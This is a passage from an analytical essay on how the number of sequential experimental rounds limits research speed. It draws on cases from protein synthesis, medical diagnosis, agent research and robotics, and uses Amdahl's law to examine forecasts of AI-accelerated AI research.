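| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of choosing among GPT-5's designs | Similar cost, higher yield |

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives a total of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates for the six rounds. Smith and colleagues use nearly the same figures for the whole project, but assign only 480 plates and 29,527 recipes to the rounds themselves. (The rows of the table add up to 28,008.)

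Six is the number of times GPT-5 designed a batch, but the project also included other steps that had to wait for a result. During the first round, staff changed several stock solutions after early plates gave uneven results. After the fourth round, they picked the best recipes and retested them in larger plates and in tubes.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, which Olsen and colleagues described in 2025. The new recipe also yielded 27% more protein per litre. The comparison uses the published figures for the older recipe, not a side-by-side test.

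Some of the saving may have had little to do with the rounds. By these figures, a litre of the new mixture cost about $1,280, down from $1,676, and most of that drop came from using less lysate and DNA. The standard set-up gave nearly every reaction the same amounts of both, so GPT-5 did not have to discover the reduction, though it did have to find recipes that still produced plenty of protein.

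Several of the waits had a good reason. In the early plates, the typical spread among identical reactions was above 40%, so nobody could have learned much about recipes until the staff reduced it, eventually to 17%. Other waits look avoidable. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional reagents, and the staff had to order those they could buy. Many of its reasons for suggesting them came from general biochemistry, such as the high price of one group of ingredients, so it could probably have written much of that list before the first plate.

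The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when at least five things changed together. Smith and colleagues credit the combination, so the project's record doesn't show how much the first three rounds contributed. GPT-5 also beat the older recipe's performance on small plates in that round. By OpenAI's count, reaching the overall record took three rounds and two months after GPT-5 got the tools and the paper. If GPT-5 had started with both, the whole project might have taken three or four rounds.

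Some of the main findings came from comparisons within a single round. In the sixth round, for example, reactions with the cheap additive spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. One large batch could produce a comparison like that, but by the sixth round GPT-5 was choosing recipes close to ones that already worked, and the effect might have been invisible in the poor and noisy mixtures of the first round. I think this evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the project needed more than one round and fewer than six.

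A proper test would compare three versions of the project, each using 480 plates: one round of 480, two rounds of 240, and six rounds of 80. Every version would start with the same reagents, DNA, tools and papers. The test would take 1,440 plates, and more if the laboratory repeated each version to rule out luck. A cheaper test would have two copies of GPT-5 design the last round, one with all the earlier results and the other with only those from the first round. The robots would run both sets of designs on the same day. If the second set did as well as the first, the rounds in between were unnecessary.

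The aptamer search by Cutts and colleagues allows a rough version of this comparison. If its three rounds were equal in size, 7% of all the new designs tested had bound to myoglobin after two rounds, and 16% after three. In a single round three times as large, about 10% would have bound, assuming the extra designs were as good as those in the first round.

Feedback therefore seemed to hurt after two rounds and helped only in the third, once the agents had stopped trusting a misleading predictor. They needed a measurement to learn that it was misleading, but perhaps not two full rounds. Deliberate checks of the predictor in the first batch might have exposed the flaw ten days earlier. Shanehsazzadeh's protein designs, whose predictors were backed by far more past measurements, needed only one round for most targets.

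### Diagnosis one test at a time

Doctors investigating a puzzling illness also work in rounds, because one test result often determines which test to order next. Microsoft's MAI-DxO does the same with simulated patients, starting with a little information about each. It asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis, as Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs* explained for an earlier version. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and challenge each other's reasoning.

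The journal *Science* published the results in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

Park (2026), in a Korean report on MAI-DxO, reports that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got only 22% right. Physicians who could use textbooks and web searches scored 14 points higher. Those sources contain nothing about the particular patient, so if the two groups were equally able, the difference came from knowledge that was available before the first test.

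Better thinking probably explains much of the system's lead as well. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the same study, writes that stronger underlying models produced a large part of the improvement and the panel added a further gain. Sizov also notes that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, but neither took part in the comparison, in which the physicians worked alone.

None of this shows how many rounds a case needs. Microsoft scored the system on accuracy and on the estimated cost of its tests, which Park reports was a half to a third of what existing systems needed. But a test's cost is a poor guide to how long its result takes. An expensive scan may be ready within the hour and an inexpensive tuberculosis culture can take weeks, but the simulated patient returns both results immediately.

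Some steps have to be done in sequence, since a surgeon cannot take a sample from a tumour before a scan has located it. In other cases, a doctor could order five blood tests together but orders them one at a time to avoid paying for tests that turn out to be unnecessary. This takes more rounds but fewer tests, and a hospital in a hurry could order all five at once.

The simulation is well suited to measuring that trade because it has no delays. Microsoft could run the 304 cases again with a fixed testing budget, allowing one batch of tests, then two, then an unlimited number. The loss of accuracy under the tighter limits would measure how much the extra rounds help. It would not show whether patients do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the original simulation did not establish this either. Microsoft has arranged a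 study with real patients at a Boston hospital, where testing will involve real delays.

### Machine-learning experiments in series and in parallel

Jaiswal's *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports an equal-budget comparison for image generation, of the kind missing for laboratory work. An image generator received prompts that specified several things at once, such as the number, size and position of objects. A second model, the critic, described what was wrong with each picture, and an editing model tried to fix it.

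With a budget of 16 steps, the system could make 16 separate pictures in one round and keep the best, improve one picture 16 times, or improve two pictures side by side eight times each. The last schedule did slightly better than the other two. At larger budgets, schedules with many rounds generally beat schedules with many parallel pictures.

The rounds were therefore useful, but eight were as good as 16. A single round did worse partly because separate pictures often repeated the same mistake, so the 16 attempts were not independent. A remark from the critic gave the next attempt a different aim. Jaiswal also tested a program that chose the schedule for each prompt. It nearly matched the best fixed schedule with about 30% less computation, which suggests that many prompts did not need all their rounds.

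This is all computation, and a faster processor would shorten every round. The same is true of automated machine-learning research, where an agent proposes a change to a program, trains a model or times some code, reads the score and tries again. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), Tam, Nguyen and colleagues gave agents 100 attempts at each of ten data-science competitions, and 50 attempts to speed up each of 50 pieces of graphics-processor code. Each attempt came after the score of the previous one, so each competition took 100 rounds and each piece of code took 50, with one query per round.

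Tam and colleagues varied how much of this history the agent could see. The basic version dropped its oldest attempts when its memory was full. Another version kept a short note on every attempt and could reopen the full record of any of them. It did 1.6% to 19.2% better than the basic version, with all three language models and on both sets of tasks, so old results were evidently still useful many rounds later. The gain was smallest for the strongest model on the competitions, where it already scored 93 (100 is the gold-medal threshold).

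An agent that used these notes and deleted unused lessons won medals in 16 of 22 competitions. It outscored two earlier research agents by more than 20% on average, with the same limit of 100 attempts. All three agents made their attempts one after another, so the comparison shows that one policy used its rounds better than the others, but not that 100 rounds were necessary. An alternative would be ten rounds of ten attempts run in parallel, which could take a tenth of the time.

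Other systems fix some of the order in advance. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, which takes a research idea through four stages of experiments. It gets a first version of the program working, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which matter. The best program from each stage is the starting point for the next.

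The last boundary, at least, looks necessary, because nobody can remove parts from a method that does not exist yet. The wait is for the method itself more than for information. Within a stage, the system explores a tree of program versions, and many branches can run side by side. Yamada and colleagues found that larger trees led to better papers, as judged by an automated reviewer. But a larger tree can have more branches, longer branches or both, so the result does not separate the effect of more queries from the effect of more rounds.

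The team submitted three papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. A single success is very weak evidence of how many experiments such a paper requires.

### More steps or more thought

At each page, a web agent can think longer about what it has already seen or click on something to see more. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared these two options with equal amounts of compute, using a small language model on 62 test tasks in simulated shops, forums and other sites.

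Shen and colleagues tested an agent that normally succeeded in 23.8% of tasks. When they asked it to check again each time it declared a task finished, it took more steps and succeeded in at least 28%. Using the same computation to think longer before each action gained less than three percentage points, as did generating several candidate actions and taking a vote.

Shen and colleagues attribute the difference to the new information each step can bring in. This fits the data processing inequality, but the experiment had only 62 tasks, so a gain of about four points is two or three extra successes. Asking the agent to check again also prompted more thought, and too many checks made it change right answers to wrong ones.

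A larger test, with 427 tasks on real websites, is more informative, but its results are less straightforward. Shen and colleagues trained copies of the model with different limits on the number of steps per task.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| At most 10 steps | 59.1% |
| At most 30 steps | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 during training | 64.8% |

The model allowed 30 steps from the start of training began browsing aimlessly and ended up performing worse than the untrained model. The model whose limit rose gradually benefited from the extra steps because it learned to go back and start new searches on hard tasks, while taking direct routes on easy ones.

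The steps often had to be taken one at a time because an agent finds a link only after opening the page that contains it, as in pointer chasing. But someone comparing ten hotels from a list can open all ten pages at once. Shen and colleagues did not test whether the steps had to be sequential. Their voting method generated several possible actions but carried out only one, so it added reasoning but no observations. They could have tested this by comparing their agent with one that had ten browser windows and the same total number of page views.

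### Teams of agents

Dividing work among several agents is another way to run queries in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. It kept the total computing budget about equal, so an agent working alone got more steps in a row than each member of a team. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing the same budget spent in series and in parallel.

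| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

To build a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the blocks in the right places and then crafts the wall. Each step depends on the one before, so a team can't divide the work. In the recorded runs, one agent researched the recipe, a second checked materials that everyone could already see, and a third did the only useful work. Messages between them used up the budget.

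In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others looked for news and market data. All these documents existed before the task began, and most of the searches did not depend on each other, so the single agent did not need to run most of them one after another. Doing so was a poor choice because it ran out of steps before it had searched widely enough.

These figures do not measure the effect of rounds alone, because teams also lose some information each time an agent summarizes its findings for the others. The figures will also change as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to bring no benefit once a single agent succeeded in more than about 45% of tasks. In financial analysis, the single agents of 2025 averaged 35%, so teams of stronger models may already have lost much of the 81% advantage. An experiment could isolate the effect of rounds by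 having one agent work alone and send its searches in batches of one, two or five.

Enlarging a team also stops helping at some point, even when the team can divide the work. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), groups of agents that built web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight members, and total text use rose with every added agent. These results measure text use rather than speed, so a company in a hurry might still prefer 20 agents.

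### Robots that follow a program

In robotics, the number of rounds depends on whether the model or a program it wrote does the observing. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled simulated robots in two main ways. In direct control, the model received the robot's sensor readings, chose the forces for the next instant, and repeated this until the trial ended. In programmatic control, the model wrote a short program beforehand, which then chose the forces.

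A four-legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance, but the models could give only one every few seconds, so the direct method would fail at once on a real robot. Berman and colleagues therefore stopped the simulated clock whenever a model was thinking. At the models' speed, two seconds of balancing would take roughly 7 to 14 minutes of thinking.

Even with the clock stopped, writing a program often worked better than driving the motors directly. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers for the four-legged robot that were nearly as good as those of the best Claude models, but did far worse when they drove the motors themselves. Some newer Claude models could keep the robot balanced for almost two seconds either way. No model got a humanoid robot up from the floor by any method.

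The programs still need feedback. A controller reads the sensors before every command, so it uses as many observations as the model would have. Only the thinking has moved to before the trial, as with Foster and colleagues' network for choosing experiments. Each round within the trial now takes little time, because a small program can respond in far less than a hundredth of a second.

In one test, the model got no camera feedback while the robot moved. It saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every movement command before the robot set off, so it couldn't correct mistakes. The models generally struggled at first, but all of them improved when Berman and colleagues allowed practice runs on the same course. Claude Mythos Preview did well after one example, while the Opus models needed several.

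Here the rounds are easy to count, because each practice run is one query, and the model uses the result to write its next plan. A different model needed fewer rounds for the same hallway, so at least some of the Opus models' rounds came from how they learned, not from the task. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded after 20 practice runs. A fair comparison would let the same models steer through that course with a camera. If they succeeded on the first run, small observations along the way would have replaced more than 20 complete trials.

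Programs also improved from trial to trial. On the simpler control tasks, newer and older Claude models mostly did about equally badly on the first attempt, but the newer ones then did better by learning from their failures. Such attempts take little time in simulation. With a physical robot, Berman and colleagues could run only a few trials because they had to run them one after another. A second robot would have doubled the number of trials per day, but a model that needed five practice runs in a row would still have had to wait for all five.

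## From the number of rounds to the speed of a whole project

A project's length depends on how many rounds it has, how long the team thinks before each one and how long the results take to arrive. With R rounds,

total time = (thinking₁ + latency₁) + (thinking₂ + latency₂) + … + (thinking_R + latency_R)

If the next decision needs all of a round's results, the round's latency is that of its slowest query. The formula assumes that the team does not plan the next round while it waits. Time spent making objects, such as a cell line, is additional.

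In the coating example, each of the six rounds takes three days of thinking and four days in the salt bath.

| Change | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × (3 + 4) | 42 |
| Thinking 2 times faster | 6 × (1.5 + 4) | 33 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 6 × (0.3 + 4) | 25.8 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 6 × (0.03 + 4) | 24.2 |
| Instant thinking | 6 × (0 + 4) | 24 |
| Half the latency | 6 × (3 + 2) | 30 |
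| Half the rounds | 3 × (3 + 4) | 21 |

Doubling the speed of thought saves nine days, but going from 100 times faster to instant saves less than five hours. Halving the number of rounds saves more time than even instant thinking, because each round removed saves both its thinking time and its wait. It is also the hardest change to make, since the example assumes that the team already uses as few rounds as it can. The team would need something new, such as a bath that holds far more samples or data from another laboratory. Once thinking takes no time, halving either the latency or the number of rounds would cut the remaining 24 days to 12.

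### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

The coating team spends 18 of its 42 days thinking, so p is about 0.43. Thinking 100 times faster makes the project 1.74 times as fast, and the limit is 1.75 however fast the team thinks. A project that is 90% thinking could become up to ten times as fast.

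Amdahl's law takes the number of rounds as given, but faster thinkers may also choose better experiments and so need fewer rounds. Suppose a different team uses nine rounds for a job that needs six, and could find the six-round plan by thinking ten times as long before each round. At ordinary speed, the extra thought would lengthen the project from 9 × (3 + 4) = 63 days to 6 × (30 + 4) = 204. If the team thinks 100 times faster, the extra thought adds only a few hours per round, and the project takes 25.8 days, compared with 36.3 if the team keeps its nine rounds. Fast thinking can therefore save more time than Amdahl's law predicts for a team that has been using more rounds than it needs, although six waits of four days remain.

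### Thirty copies of every researcher

AI research is an obvious place to apply these formulas, because AI systems already do part of the thinking in it and may come to do nearly all of it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered such a scenario. Each employee would have 30 digital copies with the same skills, and each copy would think 30 times faster than a person, so the copies would do 900 times as much thinking as the employees. Computing for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on separate computing.

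| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years, 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months, 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year, 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times, rising to 5 or 10 |

Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. If thinking became 30 times faster and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a twofold speed-up if thinking took 52% of the time and a twentyfold one if it took 98%. The third researcher's forecast did not require thinking to take 98% of the time, because that researcher also expected the experiments to change. The researcher expected experimental work to become ten times faster by running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible,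 and two to four times faster by designing them better. The first researcher put these gains at only 5% and 15%, respectively. Much of the disagreement was about how much thinking can improve experiments.

For small experiments, writing the code takes most of the time, so fast programmers could run many more of them. But some techniques work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on small models might have dropped it. One researcher thought that competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as possible. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that the copies would pick more of those.

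One researcher pointed to robotics, where progress depends on data from the physical world, and advised using the extra thought to build laboratories that return results quickly, which would reduce the latency term in the formula.

These guesses come from five people in the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

### Scarce computing and serial dependence

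One interviewee said that experiments are already backlogged for lack of computing power. More hardware can clear a backlog, but it cannot help in the same way when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose a project needs five rounds of 20 training runs, and each run occupies one cluster of chips for a day.

| Clusters | Days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 |

Up to 20 clusters, the project speeds up in proportion to the hardware. The other 980 clusters would help only if the laboratory could use them to merge rounds or shorten a single run. Splitting a run across more chips shortens it only up to a point, because a training run is a long series of small updates to a model's weights, and each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. Adding more chips of the same kind would eventually stop speeding up these updates, though faster chips would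 still speed up every one.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats limited computing and slow processes as separate obstacles. The most important slow process seems to be training a new leading model, which can take three months or more. Developers can avoid some of these waits by improving an existing model several times after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues write that nobody has direct evidence on how much slow processes hold research back, or how much the workarounds can help.

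They project that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if AI systems did all AI research, extra research effort were as productive as it has been in the past, and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, which is much shorter than a three-month training run. Developers could keep up the faster pace only if most of the gains came from shorter runs or from changes to models they had already trained.

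A minimum time per cycle also limits how sharply progress can accelerate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies cycles in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and calls the time for one cycle the generation time. Ord recounts an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computers double in speed in two years, the faster computers do the research for the next doubling in one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the speed would become infinite. But if no doubling could take less than three months, computers would be only 32 times as fast after four years, and would then become 16 times faster every year.

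Ord proves that if each cycle takes at least some minimum time, progress cannot become infinite by a fixed date, however large the gain in each cycle. It can still be faster than exponential. Cycles in AI research range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a new way of making chips. Ord expects the quick cycles to run out of improvements if the rest of the process stays the same.

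### How many researchers can work at once

Economists' standard models of research leave out serial dependence. In these models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this cannot hold for very large numbers of researchers. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

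Trammell therefore adds a second quantity to the models, *parallelization technology*, which is anything that lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Examples are an accurate simulator of the factory line and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can put to use.

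In the past, Trammell thinks, researchers were usually the scarcer of the two. Automation could reverse this by multiplying the number of researchers very quickly, and the outcome would depend on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard models are right and progress keeps accelerating wherever they predict it.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology under study, progress still explodes, only later.
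- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

AI research cannot be perfectly parallel, both because experiments have what Trammell calls serial depth, meaning that some computations must wait for others, and because a laboratory cannot run every possible experiment at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross the storage needed to hold them.

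The other obstacle is coordination. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same records. But copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Hardly anyone has measured these limits. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording how much progress each group makes. The problem could be NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The results would show the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work, and how far that size rises with better coordination software.

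If extra agents stopped helping, this experiment would not fully show whether they were duplicating work or waiting for one another's results. A second version could keep the agents and the number of training runs the same and vary how often the agents see new results. If they made as much progress seeing results once a day as seeing them immediately, the work would have little serial depth. Another proposal is to examine past NanoGPT records. Improvements that work independently could have come from one large round, whereas those that help only in combination probably had to come in sequence.

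### The argument from slow companies

Some forecasters expect automation to speed up AI research greatly even if computing is scarce. A 2025 argument compares three imaginary companies that use the same total computing, about ten million chips for a year.

| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800, of middling ability | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, all among the best in the world |
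| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a firm whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years in each calendar year. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve much less in its week than the normal company does in its year. The normal company might match that week's work in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much thinking time slows research so much, gaining even more should speed it up about as much, unless today's balance between thinking and computing happens to be special. On this argument, the automated company would be at least ten times as fast as the normal one, and probably about 20 times.

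One objection is that the slow company would do badly mainly because current methods do not suit it. For example, training a leading model takes longer than a week. A company that had always worked under such limits would have developed training methods that finish in a day, and might not be so far behind. Another objection is that 1,000 groups of AI researchers might find the same 20 insights 50 times over.

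The argument leaves out serial waiting by design. In its hypothetical case, the slow company's chips run each step 50 times faster, so both companies can fit the same sequences of experiments into their working time. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of scarce computing, but it means the conclusion does not apply to waits that no amount of thought can shorten.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between computing and labor, which measures how readily a company replaces one with the other when their prices change. If it is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing leads the company to use 2% more computing per employee. Extra thinking can make up for missing computing if the elasticity is above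 1, but if it is below 1, the available computing limits progress however much thinking the company adds.

Their answer depends entirely on whether they count units of computing or experiments close to the size of the largest models. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it. The elasticity is therefore 2.58 when they count units of computing, which means that thinking is a good substitute for computing. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. The elasticity is −0.10 when they count such experiments. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking cannot replace large experiments at all.

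The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its main models. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Which estimate is right depends on whether small experiments remain informative as models grow, and the researchers in the interviews disagreed about that. Both estimates also concern only the amount of computing, so they would be the same whether the experiments ran side by side or one after another.

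### Other fields of research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks the same question about research in general. The model divides research into tasks, some for people and some for machines, and treats the rate of progress as an average of the output on each task. The type of average determines how much the weakest tasks hold back the rest. In a harmonic mean, if one of two equal inputs grows without limit, the average only doubles. Amdahl's law is a harmonic mean. Jones and a co-author studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields in 2019 and found that the harmonic mean was about right for the typical field.

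The table gives the largest possible speed-up per dollar under this average, if a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour costs.

| Tasks that AI does infinitely well | Largest speed-up |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines do now | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines do now | 2.25 times |
| Those, plus 25% of the tasks people do now | 4 times |
| Those, plus 90% of the tasks people do now | 225 times |

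For a large speed-up, the share of tasks that AI can take over matters more than how well it does them. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to do at least about half of what human researchers do now. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where much of the work is experiment. Modest gains would still matter. If economic growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as rich as today.

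In one respect, these figures are too high for slow experiments. If a third of the work took no time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 by assuming that the money saved goes to the remaining tasks and makes them 1.5 times as fast. That assumption is reasonable if those tasks are short of staff or computing. But spending 1.5 times as much on the salt bath would not shorten the coating team's four-day wait.

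### The pace of AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial part of the work at the companies that build them. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Google gives no such figure, and reports only that AI plays some part, varying by task, in almost all its coding, technical design and generating of research ideas.

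Neither report measures the speed of research. If the 26% of Anthropic's work had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, the whole process would be 1.35 times as fast by Amdahl's law. The actual speedup could be smaller, because the AI's share still takes time and may consist of tasks that nobody was waiting for. It could also be larger if AI helps people do the other 74% or choose better experiments.

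Public records of discoveries are a more direct measure. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compares three areas in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). The clearest acceleration is in finding security flaws in software. The data-transfer tool cURL had 9 published flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, and the encryption library OpenSSL went from 6 to 39 by early August. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much less.

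METR found some acceleration in mathematics, though it is harder to measure there. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July, and AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, so METR's note probably understates the change.

The third area, making algorithms more efficient, is the closest to AI research and showed no clear acceleration. METR looked at seven long-running series, including chess programs, software for planning problems and the NanoGPT contest. AI has contributed five improvements to NanoGPT, but they account for a fairly small share of the overall progress.

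Slow feedback cannot easily explain this. In one of the seven series, contestants compete to train a program to recognise small images in the shortest training time, and an AI-designed entry holds the acknowledged record at about two seconds. Even if every improvement had to wait for the one before, thousands of such runs would fit into a day. The gains may be harder to find, or people may have spent less on looking for them than for security flaws.

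AI companies may also be keeping their best improvements secret, which METR considers quite plausible, though they have announced a few. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient.

Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell how much of the remaining delay in AI research comes from thinking, scarce computing or serial dependence. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training of a model and for the reinforcement learning that follows. A company's own records could show more if they included, for each experiment, the times when researchers had all the information to specify it, when chips became free and when the result arrived. A long gap before the chips became free would point to scarce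 computing, which more hardware can relieve. If experiments started promptly but most needed the result of an earlier one, more hardware of the same kind would help very little.
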